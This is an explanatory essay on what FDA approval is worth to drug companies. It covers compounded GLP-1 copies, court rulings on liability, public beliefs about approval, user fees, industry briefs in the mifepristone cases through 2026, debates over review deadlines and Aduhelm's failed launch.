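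In early 2026 the online health company Hims & Hers began offering a copy of the new Wegovy pill. FDA commissioner Marty Makary promised "swift action" against companies that mass-marketed illegal copies (Palmer and Koblitz 2026, *The Government’s Warning Shot?*). Hims & Hers withdrew the pill under legal threats, but many other companies kept selling copies. In September the FDA was still accusing a major pharmacy of making copies in "inordinate amounts", according to CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?*.

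In a Gallup survey from the summer of 2026, 19% of people taking GLP-1 drugs used a compounded version, which lacks FDA approval, while 68% used a brand-name product and 12% did not know which they had, according to Fox 11 Los Angeles' *Here's how many Americans say they are now taking GLP-1 drugs*. Gallup attributed a shift away from brand-name products to the lower price of compounded ones. Pifer Parduhn (2026) reports in *‘Selling and marketing snake oil’* that defenders of compounding also argue that it widens access and helps patients who need a version made for them.

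The sellers seem to think that approval attracts customers. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* reports that some claimed their drugs came from an "FDA-approved pharmacy". Compounding pharmacies don't need FDA approval, so the phrase only made sense as a way to benefit from the agency's reputation.

Even an honest seller of copies benefits from the FDA's work. A buyer who knows that the FDA approved Wegovy may reasonably expect another product containing semaglutide to cause weight loss too. Novo Nordisk paid for the trials that created this confidence, and only the law can reserve the resulting sales for the company that did the testing. But the buyer's reasoning is incomplete, because approval also covers the factory and the finished product. In October 2026, one compounder recalled a copy of Zepbound (Gardner, 2026, *GLP-1 compounder issues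 recall for copycat Zepbound*).

Early results and publicity can create demand for a treatment before any official decision, and some people don't wait for approval. *Lilly files six lawsuits in bid to shut down 'black market'* (Jensen, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Lilly sued sellers who claimed to offer retatrutide, an experimental weight-loss drug that the company had not yet submitted to the FDA. European heart doctors similarly took up stents while the American trials were still under way.

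### Lawsuits and foreign regulators

Whether FDA approval protects a company from lawsuits by injured patients depends on what the company sells. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one against a patient whose balloon catheter had burst in his artery. The FDA had approved the catheter through its most demanding procedure for devices. A 1976 law forbids states to set safety requirements for devices that differ from or add to the federal ones, and the Court held that a lawsuit under state law could amount to such a requirement.

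A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court decided the opposite for a drug. Diana Levine, a musician, had lost part of her arm after an injection of the anti-nausea drug Phenergan reached an artery. A Vermont jury found the warning on the label inadequate and awarded her more than $7 million. Wyeth argued that the FDA's approval of the label protected it from the suit. The Court upheld the verdict by six votes to three, because the law on drugs had no clause like the one for devices and Wyeth could have strengthened its warning without waiting for the FDA.

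The FDA had approved both products, so the difference came from the law, not from how much the judges trusted the agency. Congress can decide whether approval brings legal protection. That protection probably isn't a large part of what approval is worth to most drug companies, since makers of new drugs eagerly seek approval without it.

The value of FDA approval in other countries is harder to estimate. Since January 2024, Britain's medicines regulator has been able to rely on decisions by the FDA and several other agencies, and it can finish the simplest of these reviews in 60 days. This saves a company time and repeated work, but regulators abroad still make their own decisions. European regulators, for example, accepted Outlook's drug, which the FDA refused.

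### What people think approval means

Many Americans overestimate what FDA approval guarantees. The physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin surveyed 2,944 adults for *Communicating Uncertainties About Prescription Drugs to the Public* (2011). They found that 39% thought the FDA approves only "extremely effective" drugs, and 25% thought it approves only drugs without serious side effects.

The study also included an experiment in which participants chose between two cholesterol drugs, one shown to prevent heart attacks and the other shown only to lower cholesterol. They also chose between a newly approved heartburn drug and one that had been on the market for eight years. Some participants first read a short explanation of why these differences matter. The explanation raised the share who chose the cholesterol drug shown to prevent heart attacks from 59% to 71%, and the share who chose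 the older heartburn drug from 34% to 53%. Some people had apparently taken approval alone to mean that the drugs in each pair were equally well proven.

Doctors can make similar mistakes. In a survey that Schwartz and Woloshin published with Aaron Kesselheim and others in 2016, about seven in ten physicians wrongly believed that a drug must have a clinically important effect to win approval. The researchers also asked about two hypothetical drugs that were identical except that the FDA had called one a "breakthrough" therapy, a status that speeds up development and can rest on early evidence. More than nine in ten doctors preferred the "breakthrough" drug. This is strong evidence that the FDA's words can influence prescribing, but these doctors did not have to weigh the label against a higher price.

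The COVID-19 vaccines offered a test outside a survey. Pfizer and BioNTech's vaccine had been available under an emergency authorisation since December 2020, and the government provided it free. On 23 August 2021, the FDA fully approved it for people aged 16 and over. The vaccine's price and their access to it stayed the same, so any direct effect on demand had to come from what people believed.

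Surveys taken beforehand disagreed about how large that effect would be. In June 2021 the health research organisation KFF found that about three in ten unvaccinated adults said full approval would make them more likely to get a vaccine. But two-thirds of all adults either thought the vaccines already had full approval or weren't sure, so KFF suspected that many of the answers expressed a general worry about safety. In *Factors Associated With US Adults' Likelihood of Accepting COVID-19 Vaccination* (2020), Kreps and colleagues asked 1,971 adults to choose between hypothetical vaccines. People were about 3 percentage points less likely to choose a vaccine if it had an emergency authorisation instead of full approval, and 16 points more likely to choose one if it was 90% effective instead of 50%.

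The approval's effect on vaccination is hard to isolate. First doses had been rising since July as the Delta variant spread, and the day after the approval the Pentagon announced that it would require the vaccine for troops. Other employers imposed similar rules. When KFF asked recently vaccinated people for their reasons that September, far more cited Delta and crowded hospitals than the FDA's decision. Approval may therefore have raised vaccination more by giving employers firmer grounds for mandates than by persuading people who were free to refuse.

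The 1938 Act made it illegal for a company to state or suggest, on a drug's label or in an advertisement, that the FDA had approved the drug. Congress lifted the ban only in 1997. During the ban, drugs carried nothing like the old "Guaranteed under the Food and Drugs Act" labels or the mark on inspected shrimp. Doctors could still infer that a new drug had passed the FDA's review, because its maker could not legally sell it otherwise. A body that can't keep products off the market has to make its verdicts visible some other way, because buyers can't infer them from a product being on sale.

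### How much depends on the power to refuse?

If companies could sell drugs without FDA approval, but the FDA still judged drugs and published its verdicts, the benefits of approval would change in different ways.

| Benefit | If companies could sell without approval |
|---|---|
| Permission to sell | No value, because every company would have it |
| Faster review | Much less value, because a company could sell while it waited |
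| Exclusivity | Little value, unless patents also kept competitors out |
| Insurance coverage | Could survive if insurers still required approval |
| Protection from lawsuits | Could survive where Congress provided for it |
| Acceptance abroad | Could survive if foreign regulators still trusted the reviews |
| Belief among doctors and patients | Could survive, but probably with less testing behind it |

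Colchicine came close to this situation between the summer of 2009 and the autumn of 2010. URL Pharma had the FDA's approval, a new trial and, from 2010, an advantage with Medicare, but its rivals were still selling the drug. It went to court to stop them, which suggests that it didn't expect approval alone to win over enough of their customers. The makers of weight-loss drugs did better against unapproved copies, keeping about two-thirds of users, but they too sought the government's help. In both cases, much of the financial value of approval depended on whether officials would enforce the law.

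Belief in the FDA's verdict should matter more for a new drug, which has no cheap version with a long record. But much of that belief comes from trials that companies run because the FDA can refuse to approve their drugs. Without that veto, the FDA would probably have less evidence to judge, as Europe's certifiers did with stents, and doctors would have less reason to rely on its verdict.

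## When have drug companies defended the FDA?

Drug companies have publicly defended the FDA when they feared losing something its decisions gave them, such as a secure approval or buyers' trust. But they fought several of the laws that gave the agency its powers, and sellers of dietary supplements fought successfully to stay outside the approval system.

### Opposition to the drug laws

When Congress first considered replacing the 1906 Act in 1933, makers of patent medicines led the opposition. They claimed the bill would end people's freedom to treat themselves. Many newspapers depended on their advertising. After the elixir deaths, few companies would publicly oppose a safety check on new drugs. When the new Act passed in 1938, most drug advertising stayed under the Federal Trade Commission, as the industry had wanted.

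In 1962 the Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association objected most strongly to the parts of Senator Kefauver's bill that threatened to lower drug prices, such as a plan to make a company with a patent on a new drug license it to competitors after three years. That June, industry lawyers met privately with government officials and Senate staff, and they agreed on a much weaker bill. The thalidomide story broke a month later and helped Kefauver restore the requirement that companies prove their drugs are effective, but not the licensing plan.

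Companies then resisted the new law in court. The association and 37 manufacturers sued over an FDA rule about printing a drug's generic name on labels. In *Abbott Laboratories v. Gardner* (1967), the Supreme Court let them challenge the rule before the agency had enforced it against anyone. Other companies sued to keep older drugs on sale after expert panels found too little evidence that the drugs worked.

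Supplement makers had more success in resisting the FDA. In the early 1990s, the agency was preparing stricter rules on health claims for vitamins and herbs. Sellers urged their customers to write to Congress, and a television advertisement showed armed agents raiding the actor Mel Gibson's home over a bottle of vitamin C. The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 let companies sell supplements without approval and required the FDA to prove that a supplement was unsafe before removing it. A label may claim that a product supports a function of the body, but it must add that the FDA has not evaluated the claim.

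These companies had little to gain from approval. Their products were already on sale, and many contained ingredients that nobody could patent. A firm that paid for a trial of garlic pills would have helped every other seller of garlic pills. Drug companies in 1994 had already paid for their approvals, and patents kept others from selling the same drugs.

### Paying for faster reviews in 1992

By the early 1990s the FDA had too few reviewers, and companies often waited about two years for a decision. The Reagan administration had proposed charging companies for reviews, but the industry objected that the fees might replace tax money without making decisions faster.

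The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 met that objection. It required the fees to supplement the agency's existing budget and pay only for drug reviews. In return, the FDA promised that by 1997 it would review 90% of standard applications within 12 months and 90% of the most urgent ones within six. The main drug and biotechnology trade groups supported the deal. Smaller firms paid half the application fee and had an extra year to pay it.

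The fee for a full application started at $100,000. The FDA hired hundreds of reviewers, and over the next decade the typical wait fell by about half. By 2025 the fee had passed $4 million, which is still small compared with the value of an earlier decision. Recent buyers of priority review vouchers have paid about $50 million for each month saved.

The companies' fees strengthened the agency, but the companies were paying for faster reviews. The deadlines committed reviewers to answer by a certain date, but not to approve the drug. Whether the deadlines affected safety is disputed. The law expires every five years, so companies can regularly negotiate what the FDA will do with the next round of fees.

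### The vaccine makers' pledge in 2020

In August 2020 President Trump accused FDA officials of slowing COVID-19 vaccine trials for political reasons. He also said a vaccine might be ready around the November election. In a KFF poll in early September, 62% of Americans worried that political pressure would make the FDA approve a vaccine before it was shown to be safe and effective.

On 8 September the chief executives of nine companies (AstraZeneca, BioNTech, GlaxoSmithKline, Johnson & Johnson, Merck, Moderna, Novavax, Pfizer and Sanofi) published a joint pledge. In it, without mentioning the president, they promised to seek approval or emergency authorisation for a vaccine only after showing that it was safe and effective in a Phase 3 trial designed to meet the requirements of regulators such as the FDA.

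The companies had pledged to follow a standard that the FDA had already largely set. But the pledge made it harder for officials to lower that standard, because a company that used a lower one would break its word. It also reassured each company that its competitors would not gain by applying too early. In October, despite resistance from the White House, the FDA published guidance asking for a median of two months' safety data after the last dose. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization (BIO), a trade group, had urged the government to release the guidance. Pfizer waited for those data and applied on 20 November, after the election.

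Here companies had good commercial reasons to defend a strict standard, even though it could delay their own sales. A vaccine the government had bought in advance could still fail if people refused to take it, and a scandal over one company's vaccine could have damaged trust in all of them. The pledge mainly protected public confidence in the FDA's judgement, without which permission to sell would have been worth much less.

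### A judge suspends an approval

The FDA approved mifepristone, a drug that ends early pregnancies, in 2000. Groups of doctors who opposed abortion later sued the agency, and on 7 April 2023 Matthew Kacsmaryk, a federal judge in Texas, ruled that the approval should be suspended. According to KFF Health News' *Doctors' Lesson for Drug Industry*, this was apparently the first time a court had directly taken over the FDA's authority to decide which drugs Americans could buy.

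Within three days of the Texas mifepristone ruling, more than 300 executives had signed an open letter against it, according to Prakash's *300 biotech and pharma CEOs including the head of Pfizer* (2023). BioSpace's *Appellate Court Partially Blocks Texas Abortion Pill Ruling* reported that the number soon passed 480. The Biotech Sisters, an informal group of women in the industry, led the response, according to BioCentury's *Opposition to Texas mifepristone ruling unites biotechs* (2023). Drug Topics' *Hundreds of Pharma Executives Sign Open Letter Condemning Mifepristone Ruling* noted that no executives from Moderna, Eli Lilly or Johnson & Johnson had signed by the time the article was published.

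On 11 April, 169 companies, executives, investors and associations, including Pfizer, Gilead and BIO, asked the appeals court to put the ruling on hold. They did so in an amicus brief, which lets outsiders to a lawsuit advise the court. In *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Brief as Amici Curiae*, their lawyers, Harris, Devendorf, Temkin and colleagues (2023), wrote that the group held "hundreds of NDAs" and expected to file many more. According to a summary by the Center for Reproductive Rights, *Pharmaceutical Companies Amicus Brief in Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine v. FDA*, the companies argued that the judge had replaced the FDA's scientific review with his own conclusions from selected studies and anecdotes. They argued that if he could do so, any plaintiff with any motive could challenge any drug.

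The Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America (PhRMA), the main trade group for large drug companies, had filed nothing in the Texas court, and after the ruling it only repeated an earlier statement that called the FDA "the gold standard". KFF Health News compared this with the American Medical Association's long effort to stay out of abortion politics. The association filed no brief in *Roe v. Wade*, and in the decades that followed, legislators and judges took over more and more decisions that doctors had once made. PhRMA had an obvious reason to avoid the subject, since its members depend on politicians of both parties, but it did not say this was why it waited.

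After only a few weeks of silence, PhRMA (2023) filed its own brief with the appeals court on 2 May. The groups that joined it included the Consumer Healthcare Products Association, which represents makers of over-the-counter medicines. The association is the direct successor of the patent-medicine makers' group that fought the 1906 Act, and its members now sell drugs whose standing depends on the FDA.

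By then the emergency had passed. The appeals court had kept the drug's approval in force but restored some older restrictions, and on 21 April the U.S. Supreme Court put the whole Texas ruling on hold in *Danco Laboratories, LLC v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2023). In August the appeals court again sided partly with the doctors, ruling against delivery by mail and lowering the limit for using the drug from ten weeks of pregnancy to seven.

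PhRMA then asked the Supreme Court to step in, as did a larger group of companies and investors whose names filled 19 pages. PhRMA warned that the FDA's decisions would become "mere precursors to litigation" and would no longer protect a company's investment in research, Fierce Pharma reported.

In June 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously threw out the case because the doctors who had sued lacked "standing", the requirement that a plaintiff in federal court have a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. The doctors neither prescribed nor used mifepristone, and the FDA had not required them to do anything. The companies got the result they wanted, but the Court did not decide when a judge may overrule the FDA on scientific questions. The decision also gives little sign of whether the companies' warnings about investment influenced the justices.

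### Louisiana sues over the same drug

A state may be able to show an injury that the doctors could not. Louisiana bans most abortions, and in October 2025 it sued over the FDA's decision to let patients receive mifepristone without visiting a clinic. The agency had stopped enforcing the clinic requirement in April 2021, during the pandemic, and formally removed it in January 2023. Louisiana argued that doctors elsewhere could now send the drug to women in the state and defeat its ban. It also said it had spent $92,000 through Medicaid on women who had complications.

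The district judge left the FDA's decision in force while the agency reviewed the drug's safety. On Friday 1 May 2026 the appeals court overruled him and barred mail delivery of the drug nationwide. It accepted both injuries that Louisiana claimed and found that the state would probably win. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louisiana v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*, the judges objected that the FDA had relaxed its controls and then treated the resulting lack of data as support for its decision.

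This time PhRMA acted within days, filing its *Brief for the Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America as Amicus Curiae* (2026) with the Supreme Court on 6 May. In it, PhRMA answered the judges' point about missing data. The FDA no longer required prescribers to report non-fatal complications, but manufacturers still had to report every complication they learned of. Prescribers also still had to report deaths, a requirement the FDA doesn't impose for most drugs.

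PhRMA's larger concern was who could sue. Louisiana had argued that "even one dollar's worth" of extra cost was enough to give it the right to sue. Nearly every drug has side effects that a state's Medicaid programme will sometimes pay to treat, so by that argument a state could challenge nearly any approval. PhRMA feared that states would threaten lawsuits to pressure companies, and that companies could be caught between states with opposing demands. It also argued that Louisiana should have petitioned the FDA before going to court.

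The ACLU's *Summary of expert amicus briefs filed in Louisiana v. FDA* (2026) lists only one drug-industry group, PhRMA, among the FDA's main supporters at this stage. The others included medical associations, 259 members of Congress and nine former heads of the FDA. Blood Cancer United and other patient groups warned that if judges could interfere with the agency's safety rules, patients with other diseases might lose access to useful drugs.

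The following Monday, the Supreme Court temporarily blocked the order, so patients could again get the drug by mail. On 14 May the Court extended the block for the rest of the appeal, according to Law360's *State of Louisiana v. FDA*.

The companies and investors filed again on 21 July, with a different group of signatories.

| | April 2023 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations | 21 | 51 |
| Individuals | 148 | 8 |
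| Large drug companies | Pfizer and Gilead | None |
| Trade groups | BIO | Four state groups, from California, Michigan and New Jersey |

Only two organisations, the biotechnology company Nkarta and the investment firm RA Capital, signed in both 2023 and 2026, but five of the eight individuals who signed in 2026 had also signed in 2023. Several of the small companies that signed in 2026 had chief executives who had signed in their own names in 2023. Most of the organisations in 2026 were young biotechnology companies, consultancies or investment firms, and only seven gave a stock-market symbol. The 2026 signatories did not repeat the earlier group's claim to hold hundreds of new drug applications.

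The lists don't prove that large companies had stopped caring. In 2023 a judge tried to suspend an approval altogether, whereas the 2026 dispute was over how patients could get an approved drug. PhRMA, which represents many of the largest companies, had also already spoken for them. But large companies had more to lose by annoying the administration. Pfizer, for example, had agreed in September 2025 to lower some prices in return for temporary relief from tariffs. A small company with one promising drug, by contrast, may depend on a future FDA decision for almost all its value.

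The FDA also opposed Louisiana's request, but on narrower grounds than the companies, which defended the agency's 2023 decision more firmly than the government did. The agency and the makers of mifepristone said that a court order would disrupt the FDA's current review and "threaten chaos", according to Law360's *FDA, Drugmakers Urge 5th Circ. To Allow Abortion Pill By Mail*. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche, whose department represents the FDA in court, told Congress that the 2023 decision was "wrong", as Mealey's *Louisiana Urges 5th Circuit To Stay Mifepristone REMS Pending Supreme Court Review* (2026) reported. The companies' *Brief of Pharmaceutical and Biotech Companies, Executives, and Investors as Amici Curiae* defended the decision, noting that reviewers had examined 646 publications and compared reports of harm from periods with and without the clinic requirement.

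The appeals court heard the case on 9 September, and its judges seemed to doubt that the state could sue, according to Talking Points Memo's *Appeals Court Skeptical That Louisiana Can Sue FDA Over Mifepristone*. The court had not announced a ruling by early December. Another judge paused a separate lawsuit against the drug's approval until the FDA finishes its review, as Common Dreams' *Court Lets US Abortion Pill Access Continue* (2026) reported. The agency expects to finish by March 2027, according to Law360's *FDA Expects Mifepristone Safety Review Results By March*.

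### How much would lawsuits deter investment?

In both cases, companies told the courts that legal uncertainty would reduce research on new drugs. A simple calculation gives an idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a company spends *C* on testing a drug that has a probability *p* of winning approval, and that a court later cancels a fraction *q* of approvals before they have earned anything. To break even, the company needs an approval to be worth:

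- *C* / (*p*(1 − *q*))

If testing a drug costs $200 million and 12% of drugs succeed, an approval has to be worth about $1.67 billion for a company to break even. If courts cancelled one approval in 20, that figure would rise 5%, to about $1.75 billion, and companies would drop some projects that were barely worth pursuing.

The briefs do not estimate *q*, but for most drugs it is probably far below one in 20, because there has been little interest in asking a court to ban something like a blood-pressure pill. Jeremy Levin, a former chairman of BIO, argued that the danger could spread. He told Fierce Healthcare (*Biotech industry leaders file brief backing FDA against 'malicious' mifepristone challenge*) that if weight-loss drugs became politically unpopular, "we can be assured that somebody will file suit". The risk is more plausible for vaccines and contraceptives, which already have organised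 opponents. Companies might avoid those fields even if the average drug faced almost no additional risk.

### The staff cuts of 2025

In 2025 biotechnology leaders defended the FDA against the administration's cuts. In March the administration forced out Peter Marks, the agency's chief vaccine regulator, and in April it began to dismiss about 3,500 FDA employees. John Crowley, chief executive of the trade group BIO, warned that losing experienced leaders would erode scientific standards. Biotechnology executives and investors also wrote to Senator Bill Cassidy, chair of the Senate health committee, to express concern about the cuts.

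The large companies were more restrained. Several told investors that spring that their applications were still on schedule. The government had said it would spare drug reviewers, so the companies may have seen little immediate harm. States and federal employees' unions went to court over the layoffs, but the drug industry, which had gone to court to defend mifepristone, did not.

Companies may have had several reasons to file a brief in 2023 but not sue over the layoffs. An amicus brief costs little, and the 2023 brief put them on the same side as the government. A lawsuit over the layoffs would have set them against the administration that decided their applications and was threatening them with tariffs. It would also have been harder to win, because a company can't easily prove in court that losing an FDA reviewer injured it.

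The companies did challenge the agency indirectly over mifepristone. In June 2025 biotechnology leaders defended the drug after a think tank's report prompted the FDA to plan its review. The July 2026 brief cited the administration's own order on "Gold Standard Science" to attack such a report, which Louisiana was using as evidence, because nobody outside the think tank could reproduce its results. But the brief did not criticise the FDA for opening the review.

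### Predictable decisions or strict standards?

If companies mainly want predictable decisions and secure approvals, we would expect them to defend the FDA against outsiders who try to undo its decisions, but to resist new demands for evidence. Their behaviour in 1962, 1992, 2023 and 2026 largely fits. So does the exception PhRMA made for its own members. PhRMA argued in its brief that a company could still challenge an FDA decision in court, but that a state or other outsider should not be able to overturn one. Companies use that right, sometimes against each other. In 2014, Takeda asked a judge to cancel the approval of a competitor's colchicine, which fits poorly with the claim in the July 2026 brief that "FDA-approved drugs should not be subject to judicial recall."

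The same brief that defended the FDA also blamed slow and uncertain regulation for high drug prices. It praised the laws of 1938 and 1962, and PhRMA cited the 1973 *Hynson* decision, which arose from a company's fight to keep an old drug on sale. Companies seem to accept a strict standard more readily once they have built their business around it, since they have already paid to meet it and any new competitor will have to pay too.

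The hypothesis doesn't explain the vaccine pledge, in which companies defended demanding trials before any of them had a COVID-19 vaccine approval to protect. Nor does it fully explain why Novo Nordisk and Eli Lilly wanted the FDA to act against unapproved copies of their weight-loss drugs. Both cases show that companies defend strict standards when weaker ones would cost them sales. In 2020 a strict standard reassured people who might have refused a vaccine, and with the weight-loss drugs it held back competitors that had not run the trials.

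The mifepristone cases don't fully show whether drug companies wanted the FDA to be predictable or lenient, because the decisions under attack had all favoured the seller. The FDA had approved the drug and then removed restrictions on it. A clearer test would be whether companies went to court to defend a costly new restriction, or the agency's refusal of a drug that another company wanted to sell. The mifepristone review may soon provide such a test. If the FDA restores the clinic requirement on evidence that the companies have already called unscientific, they will have to choose between supporting the agency's authority and defending the standard of evidence that they say makes its decisions trustworthy.

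## When was the FDA's judgement doubted, and what happened to the value of approval?

Some economists and patients have accused the FDA of keeping useful drugs from people who needed them, while some doctors and members of Congress have accused it of approving drugs on weak evidence. For most drugs, approval kept its commercial value through these disputes. One exception was an Alzheimer's drug that the FDA approved in 2021, which earned its maker almost nothing.

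### What the 1962 law may have cost

In 1973 Sam Peltzman tried to measure what Americans had gained and lost when Congress required companies to prove that their drugs worked. Between 1951 and 1962, companies introduced an average of 42 drugs with new active ingredients each year. From 1963 to 1970 the average was 16. Peltzman used the earlier years to estimate how many new drugs the growing market would otherwise have produced, and attributed the shortfall to the law.

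The shortfall would have done little harm if the missing drugs were ones that didn't work. To check, Peltzman looked at how demand for a new drug changed as doctors gained experience with it. If many drugs before 1962 had been useless, doctors should have tried them and given them up, and this should have become rarer under the new law. He found little difference between the two periods. He then valued the missing drugs by what buyers had been willing to pay for earlier ones. According to Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), he concluded that the law had doubled the cost of developing a drug and imposed a net cost of $300 million to $400 million a year.

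Peter Temin replied that much of the decline began before 1962, but whether that is right depends on which drugs are counted. In Peltzman's figures, introductions of drugs with new ingredients were still rising slightly up to 1962. Other new products, such as new combinations of old ingredients, had already fallen from 352 a year in the late 1950s to 239 a year between 1959 and 1962. New drugs also became scarcer in Britain during the 1960s, before it required proof of effectiveness, so the American law can't explain the whole decline. FDA officials argued that the number of important new drugs had held steady and that most of the missing ones were minor.

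Peltzman's argument is weakest where it uses doctors' prescribing to judge whether drugs worked. It is hard to tell from experience whether a drug works, so doctors can go on prescribing a useless one for years. When the FDA finished most of its review of drugs from before 1962, it had judged about 1,050 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Doctors had been prescribing many of these ineffective products all along. Peltzman therefore probably underestimated how much the law saved patients from wasting on ineffective drugs, though this doesn't show that the savings outweighed the loss of useful drugs.

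Critics have also pointed to "off-label" prescribing. Once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, doctors may prescribe it for others without an FDA review of the evidence for those uses. *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020) compares this lightly regulated market with the regulated one as part of a case that the FDA does more harm than good. The comparison helps to show what doctors can do without a ruling on effectiveness, but they still rely on the safety trials and factory inspections that the FDA required for the drug's first use.

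### Why officials feared approval more than delay

Henry Miller pointed out that few people notice a delay. This is because nobody can say which patients a late drug would have saved. In 1974 the FDA commissioner, Alexander Schmidt, said he couldn't find one case of a congressional committee investigating the agency's failure to approve a drug, but that hearings criticising its approvals had been too frequent to count.

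Suppose a drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year and cause 50. Delaying it for a year would then lead to 950 more deaths than approving it. But suppose the public blames officials for every death the drug causes and for only one in a hundred of the deaths it would have prevented. Officials then face blame for 50 deaths if they approve the drug and for 10 if they wait, so an official who mainly wants to avoid blame will wait.

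AIDS patients made the harm caused by waiting for approval much more visible. They were organised, many were young, and they knew which experimental drugs they wanted. In October 1988 the protest group ACT UP brought more than a thousand people to the FDA's headquarters in Maryland, where police arrested nearly 180 of them. Most of the protesters wanted the FDA to keep judging drugs but to decide sooner. Approval still mattered to them, partly because insurers seldom paid for experimental drugs.

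The agency had already begun to move faster. It had approved AZT in March 1987, less than four months after receiving the application, because 19 patients on a placebo had died in the main trial, compared with one on the drug. That year it also gave seriously ill people easier access to drugs still in trials. Within two weeks of the protest, it issued rules that allowed treatments for life-threatening diseases to be approved after Phase 2. In 1991 it approved a second AIDS drug, didanosine, largely because the drug raised patients' counts of CD4 cells, the immune cells that the virus destroys. In December 1992 the FDA made this approach a general rule, called accelerated approval.

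The next year, a large European trial called Concorde cast doubt on the CD4 count as a substitute for survival. Patients who took AZT early had higher counts but did not live longer. In 1994 the Treatment Action Group, which former ACT UP members had founded, asked the FDA not to give accelerated approval to the drug saquinavir without a larger trial. Other AIDS groups objected angrily, and the FDA granted the approval in 1995. The dispute divided people who had all wanted faster decisions, some of whom had come to fear that patients would have more drugs but too little evidence to choose well among them.

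### Were drugs approved near a deadline less safe?

After Congress attached deadlines to user fees in 1992, delay could also visibly hurt the agency's own budget. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, point out that anyone can see a missed deadline and the penalty follows quickly, while the damage from a poor decision is uncertain and may take years to appear. Officials facing a deadline might therefore approve a drug they would otherwise have studied for longer.

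Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn tested this idea in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared drugs the FDA had approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it had approved at other times, counting how many later left the market for safety reasons or received a "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a drug's label. The FDA replied that the study contained errors and that it found no statistically significant difference in its own records.

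Carpenter conceded that the study had missed four or five warnings but said many were also missing from the FDA's records. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reported his corrected figures, and Fierce Pharma's *Study reaffirms safety flags for last-minute meds* added figures for a longer period. An odds ratio compares the odds of a problem in the two groups, so a ratio of 1 means no difference. The ratios below are calculated from the rounded percentages and do not adjust for other differences between the drugs.

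| Version of the study | Safety problems, approved just before a deadline | Safety problems, approved at other times | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 14% | 3% | 5.3 |
| Corrected, approvals from 1993 to 2005 | 15% | 5% | 3.4 |
| Extended through 2007 | 20% | 9.7% | 2.3 |

The difference was still substantial after the correction, but it was based on few drugs. The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 of the 88 drugs that the FDA approved near a deadline and 11 of the 226 others, so adding or removing a handful of warnings could change the ratio considerably.

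The deadlines changed the timing of approvals, according to the 2012 study. Before the deadlines, reviewers showed no tendency to approve urgent drugs in the sixth month. Once six months became the target, an urgent drug still under review was about eight times as likely to be approved in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the rate had fallen nearly twelvefold.

The deadlines may also have made the FDA's decisions worse, but this is less certain. Carpenter and colleagues examined 337 drugs, adjusting for each drug's disease, urgency and novelty, and for its maker's past approvals. For drugs approved just before a deadline, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.27 times as high as for other drugs, and the odds of withdrawal for safety reasons were 6.92 times as high. The researchers suspected that reviewers had cut short the last stage of their work, when they settle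 a drug's warnings. But difficult drugs may take longer to review and could cause more problems whenever they were approved.

Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli argued in *Time Enough for Safety* that the 2012 study had left out obvious factors of this kind and contained several clear errors. With cleaner data and more adjustments, they found the link was neither robust nor statistically significant. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also answered the first study, so both sides had worked on the question before. Even if the link is real, it doesn't prove that the deadlines did more harm than good, because patients also gained from faster decisions.

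### Studies promised for later

A regulator that approves drugs sooner depends more on the studies that companies finish afterwards. *Development times, clinical testing, postmarket follow-up, and safety risks* (Moore and Furberg, 2014) followed the 20 drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. The eight that received a faster review had been tested for effectiveness in a median of 104 patients taking the drug, compared with 580 for the other twelve. The FDA asked for 85 follow-up studies, and five years later companies had completed 26 and submitted another eight for FDA review. By then, five of the 20 drugs had received a new or stronger black-box warning.

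Later figures look better. Al-Faruque (2026), in *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials*, reported that companies had completed 76 of 88 follow-up trials for drugs approved between 2016 and 2023. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier one because it covers only clinical trials of safety or effectiveness. Companies may well have become more diligent, but the 2008 drugs show how long doctors can face the uncertainty that the FDA accepted at approval.

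### Aduhelm: approval that few people believed

Biogen, an American biotechnology company, developed the drug Aduhelm to remove amyloid plaques, the clumps of protein that build up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. The company stopped two large trials of the drug in March 2019 after an independent committee found that they were unlikely to succeed. A later analysis found that patients on a high dose had declined more slowly in one trial but not in the other.

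FDA staff then worked unusually closely with the company. *The High Price of Aduhelm's Approval* (2022), a report by the House Committees on Oversight and Reform and Energy and Commerce, counted at least 115 meetings, calls and substantive email exchanges within a year. The two sides also wrote a joint briefing for the FDA's outside advisers, and it did not adequately explain that some of the agency's own experts disagreed. In November 2020, the advisers voted on whether the more favourable trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, none voted yes and one was uncertain, according to Pharmaceutical Commerce (2024).

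In April 2021 a council of senior FDA experts also reacted unfavourably to ordinary approval. Three weeks later the agency told Biogen it would consider accelerated approval instead, because the drug reduced plaques. It granted that approval in June. The original label covered everyone with Alzheimer's disease, although the trials had included only people in its early stages. Three of the advisers resigned, according to AJMC (2024), a journal on managed care. One was Aaron Kesselheim, who had helped survey physicians about what they think approval means.

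Biogen had approval to sell Aduhelm for Alzheimer's, a disease that affects more than six million Americans, and it forecast internally that revenue would peak at up to $18 billion a year. It set the price at $56,000 a year and planned to spend more than $3.3 billion on sales and marketing between 2020 and 2024. Fierce Pharma reported that Aduhelm brought in $3 million in 2021, against $480 million in selling and administrative expenses. At full price, $3 million would cover a year's treatment for about 54 patients.

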